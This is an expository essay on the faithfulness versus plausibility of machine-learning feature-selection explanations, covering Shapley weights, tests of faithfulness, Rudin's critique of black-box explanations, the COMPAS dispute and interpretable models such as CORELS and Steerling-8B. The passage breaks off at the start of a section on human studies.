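# Faithfulness of feature-selection explanations, and why it is harder to guarantee than plausibility to people

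## What a feature-selection explanation claims, and what makes it faithful or plausible

A feature-selection explanation names the few parts of the input on which a machine-learning model supposedly based a single prediction. If the model scored a film review as positive, the explanation might be the word "nice". For a photograph, it might be a patch of pixels, and for a loan application, two or three columns of a table. Researchers call each of these parts a feature, and they often call the words selected from a text a rationale.

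People want these explanations for black boxes, models that are too complicated to follow or whose owners keep the workings secret. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe some typical users, including a clinician who wants to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, a developer looking for the spurious pattern behind an error, and an American lender who must by law state the principal reasons for rejecting an applicant. All of them need a faithful explanation, one that reports what the model actually did. But by looking at an explanation, they can judge only whether it is plausible, meaning whether it convinces them. An explanation can have one of these properties without the other, which is part of Cynthia Rudin's argument that explanations of black boxes can mislead. Faithfulness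 is also much harder to guarantee than plausibility.

### A subset of features, or a weight for each

Write *f* for the model, *x* for the input and *f(x)* for the prediction. Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2019), in *Can I Trust the Explainer?*, define a feature-selection explanation as a subset *S* of the features of *x*, ideally a small one, that alone leads to almost the same prediction:

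$$f(S) \approx f(x)$$

Oana-Maria Camburu's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), also requires that no proper subset of *S* give the same prediction. Without this condition, the whole input would always count as an explanation.

To run *f* on part of an input, we have to decide what to do with the rest. With text, we can delete the other words. For inputs of fixed size, the usual method is to keep the values of the features in *S* and set every other feature to a baseline value, such as black for a pixel. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) includes this method in its notation. Either way, the model may receive an input quite unlike its training data. This is a serious problem in tests that remove features, but it does no harm in the small example below.

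The main rival to selecting features is to weigh them. A feature-additive explanation gives every feature a signed number, and the numbers sum approximately to the model's output (strictly, to the output minus whatever the model returns for an empty input). Two popular methods work this way. LIME fits a linear regression to the model's outputs on many partly masked copies of the input. SHAP approximates Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players. The Shapley weight of feature *i* is

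$$w_i = \sum_{T \subseteq x \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(|x|-|T|-1)!}{|x|!}\,\bigl[f(T \cup \{i\}) - f(T)\bigr]$$

Here *T* runs over every set of features that leaves out *i*, and the bracket is the amount that *i* adds when it joins *T*. The fraction in front is the share of all possible feature orders in which exactly the features in *T* come before *i*. The weight of *i* is therefore the average change in the output when *i* is added, taken over all orders of adding the features one at a time. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who introduced SHAP, showed that these are the only weights that meet three conditions. The weights must add up to the prediction, absent features must get zero, and if a feature adds at least as much in one model as in another, whichever other features are present, its weight in the first model must not be lower.

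Camburu and colleagues use a toy sentiment model to show how much the two kinds of explanation can differ. The model checks a text for three terms in order and returns the score for the first one it finds: 0.9 for "very good", 0.7 for "nice" and 0.6 for "good". If it finds none of them, it returns 0. We know exactly how this model works, so any disagreement about how to explain it must come from the explanations.

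Take the review "The movie was good, it was actually nice." The model finds no "very good", finds "nice", and returns 0.7. The word "nice" alone would also have produced 0.7, so the selection is {nice}. (The ≈ sign needs some care here. "Good" alone gives 0.6, and with a loose enough tolerance {good} would qualify too. Camburu stipulates that a difference of 0.1 counts as significant.)

Only two words matter for the Shapley weights, so there are only two orders in which to add them. Adding "good" first raises the output from 0 to 0.6, and adding "nice" then raises it by another 0.1. Adding "nice" first raises the output by 0.7, and adding "good" then changes nothing. The average contribution is (0.1 + 0.7)/2 = 0.4 for "nice" and (0.6 + 0)/2 = 0.3 for "good". "Good" therefore gets three sevenths of the credit, even though the model never ran its check for "good" on this review.

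The gap widens with "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good." Now the model succeeds at its first check and returns 0.9, so the selection is {very, good}. Three words can move the output, and they can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | "nice" adds | "very" adds | "good" adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| nice, very, good | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 |
| nice, good, very | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |
| very, nice, good | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 |
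| very, good, nice | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| good, nice, very | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| good, very, nice | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.367 | 0.117 | 0.417 |

The weights make "nice" about three times as important as "very", even though the model stopped before reaching "nice" in this sentence. (The paper's figure of 0.116 for "very" is truncated rather than rounded.)

The weights correctly describe a whole neighbourhood of inputs, the partial versions of the sentence, in many of which "nice" does decide the score. The selection describes only this one sentence as it stands. Camburu calls these the neighbourhood and the pointwise explanation, and argues that both are legitimate ground truths and that the choice between them depends on the user. *The Struggles of Feature-Based Explanations* (2020) traces this difference to the origin of Shapley values as a rule for fair division, under which a player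 who could have won the game with other teammates deserves a share even if the actual team did not need him.

Each format also leaves out information. The weights 0.4 and 0.3 on the first review don't show that "good" was redundant. A different model, which returns 0.1 for "nice" alone, 0 for "good" alone and 0.7 for both together, has the same weights even though neither word is redundant. Weights can also reflect side effects of the deletions used to compute them. One of Camburu's examples is a model that scores only the smell of a beer and attaches each adjective to the nearest aspect mentioned in the text. It returns −0.3 on "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell" because of "peculiar". The Shapley weights nevertheless make "Tastes" about twice as important as "peculiar" (0.26 against −0.13), because the model attaches "horrible" to the smell whenever "Tastes" is missing.

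### Faithfulness, plausibility and fidelity

The definitions in general use come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a 2020 opinion piece on natural language processing by Jacovi and Goldberg. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Both notions are older, but Jacovi and Goldberg complained that much of the literature conflated them, often without saying which one a given experiment measured.

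An explanation can be faithful, plausible, both or neither. For the review containing "actually nice", {nice} is both, because the word produced the score and is a sensible basis for it. For the review that ends in "very good", {nice} is still plausible, since a reader would accept it as a sign of a favourable review, but it is unfaithful because the model returned 0.9 without checking for the word. The selection {movie} is neither faithful nor plausible.

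An explanation can be faithful but implausible when the model relies on a spurious cue, and such models are easy to find. Camburu and colleagues cite work on models that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When trained on a standard dataset, these models may rely heavily on the mere presence of "sleeping" as a sign of contradiction. For a model that did, {sleeping} would be the faithful explanation, and most people would reject it as silly. Faithful explanations are most useful in cases like this because they expose the fault, which an explainer designed to produce plausible explanations would leave out.

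Jacovi and Goldberg think explanations that are plausible but unfaithful may be the most dangerous kind. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. An unconvincing explanation would at least make the judge cautious. They also point to systems that learn to write explanations by imitating human ones. This training encourages plausible explanations but doesn't guarantee faithful ones.

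Camburu uses a separate term, correctness, for whether an explanation gives the right reasons for the right answer. "Sleeping" is a bad reason to infer a contradiction, but that is a defect in the model, not in the explanation that reports it.

Fidelity is narrower than faithfulness. Some explanations can make predictions themselves, such as a small decision tree fitted to imitate a neural network. Jacovi and Goldberg define the fidelity of such an explanation as the degree to which it reproduces the original model's decisions, which can be reported as an accuracy. A list of words predicts nothing, but feeding the words back into the model and looking at *f(S)* gives a comparable check, which Subhash and colleagues describe as a common approach. Usage varies a good deal. Subhash and colleagues treat faithfulness and fidelity as the same property, so a paper that reports high "fidelity" may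 have measured any of several things.

### The same output, the same features, the same computation

Defining a faithful explanation as one that "reflects the true reasoning process" is loose enough that people can agree on the definition and still expect different things from it. The phrase can mean at least three requirements, each stricter than the last.

The weakest is that the explanation should lead to the same output, which is all the formula *f(S) ≈ f(x)* requires. Even this is ambiguous. Shanklin and colleagues note that a reader can take a rationale to mean that its features suffice for the prediction, or that the prediction depends on them. In the first toy review, keeping only "nice" preserves the full 0.7, so the word suffices. Deleting only "nice" lowers the output by just 0.1, because the model then relies on "good", so the prediction hardly depends on "nice". The explanation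 therefore does perfectly on the first reading and badly on the second, though the facts about the model are the same. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) makes a related point when it separates evidence from interpretation and says that evidence has no meaning until someone interprets it.

Faithfulness can also require matching outputs on more than one input. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which studies large language models' explanations of their own answers, proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. The toy model shows that this is demanding. When "nice" is removed, the score is 0.6, but an observer who knows only {nice} might expect it to fall to 0, and one who has the weights would subtract 0.4 and expect 0.3.

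Requiring an explanation to name the same features the model used is stricter than requiring it to give the same output. Another of Camburu's beer models adds up its scores for appearance, smell and taste. On "The beer has an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste" the sum is 1 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 1. The words "amazing" and "appearance" alone also give 1, so {amazing, appearance} is a minimal subset that produces the same output. But the model used all three aspects, and the smell and taste scores cancelled. A drinker who cares about taste would wrongly conclude from this explanation that taste played no part. So an explanation can match the model's output exactly and still leave out features the model used.

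The strictest demand is that an explanation match the computation the program carried out. A second toy program could always look up all three phrases and return the highest score it finds. The original checks its phrases in descending order of score, so the two programs agree on every possible text. On "The movie was good, it was actually nice", the original stops at "nice", while the second program also finds "good" and compares 0.6 with 0.7. If faithfulness concerns the steps a program carried out, then {nice} describes the original better than it describes the second. A method that only feeds in texts and reads off scores cannot detect this difference, because both programs return identical scores. Even for the original, {nice} omits the failed search for "very good", which also mattered, because a subset of the words present cannot represent an absence.

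Even when we know which features a model used, how it used them can surprise people. A companion paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), considers models that pass only the selected words to the part that predicts. Such a selection is faithful by the usual standard, because the predicting part sees nothing else. But that part might rely on the number of commas in the selection, or on whether the selected words are near the start or end of the text. The user would then know which words the model used but misunderstand how it used them. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that the requirement of faithfulness is "vague and incomplete", and propose adding that the model's actual chain of decisions should match the behaviour that people read into the explanation. Human expectations would then matter in a different way than they do for plausibility,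 because they would determine what the explanation claims about the model, but not whether that claim is true.

Most published measures of faithfulness are based on the model's outputs. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight of them in a common form, and all eight use the model's scores on the original input and on altered inputs to evaluate an explanation. This is practical because scores are easier to get than a "reasoning process". But a good result is evidence about the model's inputs and outputs, and drawing a conclusion about its computation requires an extra assumption.

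### Three assumptions behind tests of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg reviewed the tests in use and found that they rely on three assumptions of this sort. They were describing common practice in the field and left open whether the assumptions are true.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Two tests follow from it. The first, the fidelity check, finds an explanation unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model's own. The second finds an explanation method unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same decisions. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter applied the second test to attention, the internal weights that many language models put on words and that researchers had been reading as explanations. They trained models to imitate an original model's predictions while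 producing different attention weights. Under this assumption, one pair of an original and its imitator is enough to show that the method is unfaithful. To show that the method passes the test, one would have to show that it gives the same explanation for every possible model that mimics the original, and nobody can list all of those models.

For feature-additive methods, a similar requirement is called implementation invariance, which means that models that compute the same function must receive the same feature weights. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists it as a formal property for comparing methods. The two toy programs make the same decisions by different steps, so the model assumption is false for them, and a method would violate implementation invariance by correctly reporting the difference.

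According to the prediction assumption, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. An explanation method therefore fails if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. One published test shifts all inputs by a constant and looks for cases where the explanation changes but the decision doesn't. A single bad pair is again enough to disprove faithfulness, but proving it would require checking a vast number of pairs, perhaps the entire input space. "Similar" also needs a threshold, and text has no natural one because words don't change by small amounts. Adding "very" before "good" in the first toy review raises the score from 0.7 to 0.9 and changes the correct selection from {nice} to {very, good}, which have no words in common. Someone who regards those inputs and scores as similar would have to call the explanations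 unfaithful, even though both are exactly right.

The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. It underlies heat maps that colour each word by its importance, and tests that check whether erasing the supposedly important words changes the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg say they do not necessarily endorse it. The toy model violates it on nearly every line of the table above, where "good" adds anything from 0 to 0.9 depending on which words are already there. As a result, erasure can favour the wrong explanation. Deleting {very, good} from the second review leaves "nice" in place and the score at 0.7, while deleting {nice, good} lowers the score to 0. The larger drop makes {nice, good} look like the better explanation, although "nice" played no part.

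So all three assumptions are better for refuting faithfulness than for confirming it, mostly for a logical reason. Each turns faithfulness into a claim about all models, all similar inputs or all combinations of features. One counterexample can refute such a claim, but no finite number of successes can prove it. It is easier to overlook that a refutation holds only if the assumption does, and in the toy cases the assumption was at fault rather than the explanation.

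Jacovi and Goldberg expected the refutations to continue whatever methods people invented, because an explanation is an approximation. It loses information, so on some inputs it will deviate from what the model did. I find this argument convincing, but it leaves open how many inputs are affected and how bad the deviation is.

They proposed asking how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and regions of the input space, rather than whether it is faithful. A method might be good enough for film reviews but useless for answering questions.

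They left the exact form of such a graded measure to others, and it is still unsettled. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses their definition and calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results vary with the task and the model. Shanklin and colleagues doubt that a better test would end the disagreement, because a list of features alone makes no definite claim that could be checked for accuracy. In their view, an auditor must first decide, based on how people will use the list, whether it means that these features were enough for the prediction, that the prediction would have changed without them, or something else.

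## Rudin's argument that explanations of black boxes can mislead

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wants courts, hospitals and lenders to stop relying on explanations of black boxes and to use models that people can read. By an explanation, Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, usually means a second model that replicates most of what the first one does. (*Nature Machine Intelligence* published the essay in 2019.) Researchers call such a stand-in a surrogate. Her reasoning comes down to five premises:

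1. An explanation with perfect fidelity would equal the model, and nobody would then need the model. Any other explanation is wrong somewhere.
2. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and the user cannot tell which.
3. An explanation can give the same outputs as the model and still use different features.
4. An explanation can be correct and leave out so much that it makes no sense. A map of the pixels that mattered may look the same for "husky" as for "flute".
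5. Where the data consist of meaningful columns, interpretable models often predict as well as black boxes, so nobody has to run these risks.

The premises are reordered here; Rudin begins with accuracy. Premises 1 to 4 support the claim that explanations can mislead, and premise 5 turns that claim into advice. Without premise 5, a hospital could reasonably accept some misleading explanations in exchange for better diagnoses.

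### Does an explanation have to be wrong?

Rudin puts premise 1 bluntly: "Explanations must be wrong." A surrogate *g* either matches the black box *f* on every input, in which case we can discard *f* and use *g*, or differs from it on at least one. This argument is hard to dispute for a surrogate meant to reproduce the whole function. If anything, it understates the problem, because even a perfect surrogate could replace a model without describing how the model worked. The two toy sentiment programs described earlier, for example, agree on every possible text but run different steps.

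An explanation of a single prediction makes a much narrower claim. "The program returned 0.7 because it found 'nice'" is true, even though it omits almost everything about the program, including what it does with "very good". Premise 1 mistakenly equates omission with error.

Rudin's own appendix has a good counterexample. Imagine a lender whose model denies a loan if any one of these conditions holds:

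- the credit history is too short and there is at least one bad past trade;
- there are at least four bad past trades;
- there is at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades.

Suppose the list has hundreds of conditions. An applicant who meets the third condition will not get the loan, whatever else is in her file. The lender can show her that one line, which is exactly true even though it is only a small part of the model.

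The line could still mislead her. If she also has four bad past trades, clearing up the delinquency won't get her the loan. The lender gave her a condition that was enough for the denial, but she may have taken it to be the only thing in her way. This is the earlier ambiguity between features that suffice for a prediction and features the prediction depends on.

Rudin could fairly answer that the example supports her argument. The lender can trust that line because somebody copied it from a model whose form is known. A neural network has no list of conditions to copy, so somebody has to find the decisive features by another method and then show that they are decisive. Premise 1 is therefore partly right. An explanation of one prediction need not be false, but nothing about a black box guarantees that it is true. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that every approximation deviates somewhere from what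 it approximates, but this doesn't apply to a reason read directly off the model, which isn't an approximation.

### What 90% agreement leaves open

Premise 2 is about the wrong errors. When a surrogate predicts "will repay" and the black box predicts "will default", anyone who compares the two outputs knows that the surrogate's explanation doesn't apply to that case. This comparison exposes the errors in the tenth of cases where the models disagree, but not those in the other nine tenths, where they agree.

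Suppose a model predicts rearrest for anyone with more than three prior offences and uses no other information. It scores 100 people, 50 from each of two neighbourhoods. In the first neighbourhood, 45 people have more than three priors, and in the second only 5 do. A surrogate with the rule "predict rearrest for people from the first neighbourhood" agrees with the model on 45 people in each neighbourhood, or 90% overall. All 100 of its explanations are wrong, because the model never used the neighbourhood. At 90% agreement, the share of wrong explanations can therefore be anything from a tenth to all of them. The argument depends mostly on premise 3.

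Rudin also infers that if we can't trust the explanation, we can't trust the black box. This inference is too strong, because a lender can measure how often a black box errs on past loans without explaining any of its decisions. Without a trustworthy explanation, the lender loses only what the explanation was meant to add, such as assurance that the model isn't using something improper.

Her example for premise 3 is the prediction of reoffending. Most such models use age and criminal history but not race. Both features correlate with race in all the datasets she has worked with, so a surrogate could mimic a model's predictions well with a rule that a person will be arrested because they are black. A judge who relied on that rule would believe something false about the model.

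A method that selects from the model's own inputs is less likely to make this mistake, since it can't pick race if race isn't an input. It can still pick the wrong one of two correlated inputs, such as criminal history when the model used age.

### The COMPAS dispute

Rudin thinks something like this happened in the controversy over COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), one of the best-known controversies about algorithms in American courts. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Judges see the scores when they make bail and parole decisions. Its maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), collects 137 variables by questionnaire and keeps the exact calculation secret.

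The investigative newsroom ProPublica alleged that COMPAS was biased against black defendants, and published its methods in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016). Part of its evidence was a regression, a statistical model that related the scores to defendants' race and other characteristics. Black defendants had higher scores even after the regression controlled for sex and criminal history.

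The company denied the charge. According to Humerick (2020) in *Reprogramming Fairness*, it answered that COMPAS predicted reoffending accurately regardless of race. The criminologists Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel also sided with the company on the main point, concluding in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that ProPublica had relied on faulty statistics and had failed to show racial bias in the tool.

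Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, asked whether any outsider could know what COMPAS computed. They started from Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which described the raw score as a weighted sum. Only two terms could lower the score, the defendant's age and the age at first arrest. So among defendants of a given age, the lowest score should belong to someone with no record whose first arrest is the current one, which makes the two ages equal. If the guide was right, plotting the lowest score at each age should produce a straight line.

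Rudin and colleagues fitted three straight line segments to the curve of the general score against age in records from Broward County, Florida. They used 100 people who seemed to have the lowest possible risk for their age. The score fell by 0.056 a year up to about age 33, by 0.032 a year from there to 50, and by 0.021 a year after that.

A bend like this can create an apparent effect of race. On the fitted curve, the score drops by 0.94 between the ages of 20 and 40 but by only 0.56 between 40 and 60, so a regression that fits a straight line to age must be off at some ages. If one racial group is younger than another on average, the race term can absorb part of that error. Rudin and colleagues argue that ProPublica's conclusion about race doesn't hold because its analysis assumed that the effect of age was linear. After they subtracted their own estimate of the age effect, the remainder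 of the score did not necessarily depend on race.

The qualifier "not necessarily" is justified because they too were approximating a secret model from its outputs. They had no data on work and education or on substance abuse, two of the five groups of questions used to calculate the scores. They acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could verify their hypotheses. Their evidence removes a reason to believe that COMPAS used race, but it doesn't prove that it didn't.

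ProPublica's complaint relied on more than the regression. It also relied on a definition of unfairness based on the results of the scores. Rudin and colleagues found that, by this definition, a model that uses only age is as unfair as COMPAS. Whether that finding is a defence of COMPAS or a criticism of the definition, the dispute is about fairness and doesn't depend on knowing which features COMPAS used.

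The company replied in a journal discussion. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, quote its representatives, Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, as saying that their critics had mistaken "a clearly informal description" for a technical one. The representatives said that the guide was for practitioners and that transformations of the variables were beyond its scope. Rudin and colleagues answered, "It is an equation!" They took the company's reply as a sign that COMPAS may transform age nonlinearly, as they had conjectured.

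Jackson and Mendoza also made stronger points. They said that every agency using the tool already had full access to its variables and scoring logic. Rudin and colleagues responded that the defendant doesn't have this access and learns only that the calculation is proprietary. They conceded more about the 137 variables, agreeing that the violence score depends on at most 26 of them.

That concession affects another of Rudin's objections to complicated models. She supposed that clerks make a typing error on 1% of entries, and inferred that more than half of all questionnaires with 130 or more entries would contain an error. If errors are independent, the figure for 130 entries is about 73%. But if a score uses 26 entries, the chance of an error in at least one of them is about 23%. This is much lower, though still worrying when the score affects somebody's liberty.

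COMPAS is a somewhat awkward test of explanations in general. Rudin notes that, judging by its documentation, it would count as an interpretable model if the company published it. It is a black box because it's secret, and the outsiders who tried to explain it lacked many of its inputs and couldn't run it on their own cases. The dispute shows that a surrogate built from whatever columns are available can identify the wrong feature, and that the mistake can go unnoticed for years. It is weaker evidence about explanations from an auditor who has the model and can change its inputs one at a time.

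### The husky and the flute

Premise 4 is about explanations that do point to the model's own inputs. A saliency map shades each pixel of an image by how much it mattered to the model's score for a given label. Rudin reproduces two maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. She explains that saliency maps tend to highlight edges, so the maps for different labels look alike.

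Both maps could be faithful. The dog's face may well have mattered to both scores, by raising one and lowering the other, or through different patterns in the same pixels. But if the face is highlighted beside the word "husky", most of us will assume that the network recognised the face of a husky. The same region highlighted beside "flute" doesn't support that explanation. The selected region is meant to show only where the relevant information is, so readers are adding their own assumption about how the network used it.

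Rudin objects to showing maps only for the correct label. If the maps for all labels were identical, they would look just as convincing for a model that was always wrong. Her example is an illustration using one photograph from a low-stakes task, so it doesn't show how often this happens. But it suggests an easy precaution, which is to compute the explanation for a second label and see whether it changes.

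### Useful falsehoods and degrees of faithfulness

There are two good replies to the demand for exactness, one of which comes from the philosophy of science. Physicists often treat the molecules of a gas as points that exert no forces on one another. This is false, but engineers can use the resulting law to predict quite accurately how the pressure in an ordinary tank will rise with temperature. Philosophers such as Will Fleisher and Emily Sullivan have similarly argued that falsehood alone doesn't disqualify an explanation of a machine-learning model.

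The strongest form of the reply is that understanding anything requires simplification. A neural network's weights describe it completely and accurately, but that description is no use to a clinician. A good simplification can show a dependence that is hard to see in the full description. On this view, a straight-line approximation to a curved model is a legitimate idealization if it answers the question at hand. The clinician may want to know which findings push the risk estimate up for patients like this one, and a crude local model may get that right even though its equation differs from the network's.

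But an engineer knows when the gas law fails, for instance at very high pressures, whereas the user of a surrogate seldom knows its limits. In the COMPAS case, if Rudin and colleagues are right, assuming that scores vary linearly with age distorted the answer to the question people were asking, which was about race. The same assumption would have been harmless in a study of how scores vary by county. The idealization reply defeats the claim that explanations "must be wrong", but whoever offers an explanation still has to show that what it distorts doesn't matter for the explanation's purpose.

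Rudin would keep many of these methods, despite what her slogan suggests, but she would call their results "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. For example, a table of average COMPAS scores by race is an accurate summary even if the formula doesn't use race, and fewer readers would mistake it for a description of the formula if it were called a summary.

The other reply, from Jacovi and Goldberg, is to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. They call a strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn", and if no method is strictly faithful, we can't use that standard to choose between methods.

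How faithful an explanation needs to be depends on who is using it. A developer looking for bugs can tolerate ten false leads in a hundred, since they will investigate each one anyway, though Rudin would object that the developer now has two models to troubleshoot. In court, an average faithfulness grade of 90% doesn't tell the judge whether the explanation in a particular defendant's case is among the good ones, and the judge has no further test to run. The court would need a grade for that single explanation. The proposal allows for such grades, but until someone can establish one, Rudin's objection still applies in court.

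### How much accuracy an interpretable model costs

Premise 5 offers a way out of these difficulties for anyone free to choose the model. Rudin's showpiece is a set of rules for predicting arrest within two years:

- If the person is 18 to 20 years old and male, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three priors, predict arrest.
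- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

This is the entire model. On the Broward County data, its rates of true and false positives and negatives are similar to those of COMPAS, with its 130 or more factors. It looks like a rule of thumb, but an algorithm called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) found it by solving

$$\min_{f}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f\text{ misclassifies person }i]+\lambda\cdot\text{size}(f)\right)$$

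where *f* ranges over lists of if-then rules and size means the number of rules. The parameter λ sets the price of complexity. At λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Problems of this kind are computationally hard, because the number of possible lists is enormous. CORELS relies on theorems that rule out most of them unseen, and it found the optimum for Broward County in under a minute.

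Matching COMPAS isn't a very demanding test, because experts designed it by hand and it is right only about 65% of the time. Rearrest may be so hard to predict from such data that a complex model can't do better than a simple one. But Rudin also cites studies of several kinds of crime in which interpretable models did about as well as standard machine-learning methods. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from reading the results, spotting mistakes in the data and trying again, which is easier with a model people can read.

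The clearest example is a 2018 contest run with the credit-scoring company FICO. The organisers asked entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. A Duke team that included Rudin found that interpretable models were about as accurate as black boxes on the contest data. The team submitted an interpretable model instead and won a separate recognition prize from FICO.

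Rudin suggests that accurate simple models often exist because a finite dataset rarely singles out one best model. Many quite different models predict about equally well, and she calls the collection of them the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. She offers this as a hypothesis, qualifying it with "probably" and "if this theory holds".

The same multiplicity causes problems for explanations. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which models with nearly identical accuracy gave opposite-signed weights to the same feature. A perfectly faithful explanation of one such model would describe an accident of training. Replacing a black box with a rule list doesn't remove that accident, but it lets everyone see which of the many adequate models the institution has chosen.

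Premise 5 has two limits. First, Rudin confines her strongest claim to structured data with meaningful features, and she agrees that the choice of algorithm matters much more for photographs and sound. Second, the premise applies only to people who build or buy models. People outside the institution, such as ProPublica's reporters or a defendant, cannot replace COMPAS with a rule list, so they need an explanation of the model in use, however good the alternatives might have been.

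Under a modest proposal from Rudin, organisations that introduce a black box for high-stakes decisions would have to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. They would therefore have to try some of these methods, which would at least improve the evidence.

### Checking the label "inherently interpretable"

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the "inherently interpretable" models Rudin recommends should face the same tests as post-hoc explanations, rather than be assumed interpretable. Their example is attention, which was treated as a built-in explanation until studies such as Wiegreffe and Pinter's cast doubt on it.

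The warning has little force against the CORELS list, because anyone can run the four lines by hand and confirm that they produce the prediction. It matters more as models get larger. Rudin describes a neural network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with prototypes, which are parts of training images, and adding up the weighted similarities. The similarities determine the answer, so in that sense the explanation is the computation. But the network also learns what counts as similar. A prototype shows that the network found two patches alike, and people have to guess in what respect. The caption under Rudin's example accordingly says that one prototype "seems to be comparing the bird's head" with the typical head of a sparrow.

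Language models are a harder test, both of this label and of the claim that interpretability needn't cost accuracy. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs, which developed the model they report on, trained an eight-billion-parameter language model called Steerling-8B with a layer of concepts just before its output. The model's score for each possible word is an exact sum:

$$\ell_y=\sum_{c}\phi_c(y)+\rho(y)$$

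Here φ<sub>c</sub>(y) is the contribution of concept *c* to the score of word *y*, and ρ(y) is a residual that no concept accounts for. More than 33,000 of the concepts have human-readable labels, which the model learned from annotated training text. About three times as many are unlabeled, because the model formed them itself during training.

Madsen and colleagues call the result competitive with ordinary models of similar size. The average benchmark scores, in per cent, allow a less flattering description:

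| Model | Base version, seven benchmarks | Instruction-tuned version, six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not reported |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction tuning, the base version is about 11% below the average of its peers, which is roughly what Madsen and colleagues claim. After instruction tuning, it is 26% below. None of the peers is a current frontier model.

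Neither figure shows how much performance is lost to interpretability, because the peers were trained with between 2 and 16 times as much computing power. Steerling-8B's developers also acknowledge some ordinary mistakes. The training text contained little mathematics or code, and for much of the first training run they hid too many of the words the model needed as context.

A fairer comparison uses pairs of smaller models that are identical except that one has the concept layer. Madsen and colleagues trained such pairs across a thousandfold range of computing power and found no sign that the penalty grows with scale. The size of the penalty is harder to estimate. In both types of language model they tested, the fitted curves show error falling faster with the concept layer than without it, and if extended far enough, they would give the interpretable model the lower error. Madsen and colleagues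 attribute the faster fall to the list of concepts, which stays the same size however small the model is and takes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models. This makes the smallest models perform worse, so the later improvement looks steeper than it is.

Removing the residual would have made the model more interpretable by forcing every prediction through the concepts. But in a trial with a smaller model, removing it reduced capability so much that the researchers kept it. In the final model, concepts account for about 89% of the total size of the contributions to a word's score. That figure includes unlabelled concepts, which make up as many as 128 of the at most 160 concepts that can contribute to any one score.

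By Rudin's standard, Steerling-8B is only lightly constrained. Its last step can be inspected, but the layers that determine which concepts are active are still an ordinary large network. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this when they define inherent interpretability as a guarantee for specified questions, not a claim that people can understand the whole model. They also accept that a label can be incomplete. The sum would still be exact even if a concept called "sports" carried hidden information about gender.

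The developers' own tests support Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to verify. If the model really uses its concepts to write, boosting a concept should make the corresponding subject appear in the text. After the first training run, this worked unreliably. Roughly a third of the concepts never became active however strongly the developers boosted them, because training had not included such interventions. The developers added them to the next stage of training, and the average score for how strongly the intended concept appeared in the text rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2.

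## Studies with people: what their approval shows and what it cannot show

Guide Labs could test its concepts because it could intervene in the model. Most people who receive an explanation can't do that, so they compare it with what they know about the subject and decide whether it sounds right. Researchers have often evaluated explanations the same way, by asking people what they think of them, so the resulting scores measure plausibility.

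### Ratings, rankings and overlap

The simplest method is to have people rate an explanation on a scale or choose between two. With more than two explanations, people can rank them, as radiologists have done. In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019), workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, compared the passages that two text classifiers highlighted. One classifier had been trained on passages that people had marked, and the workers judged that its highlights supported its decisions better. This is roughly what we should expect, since its training taught it to highlight what people highlight.

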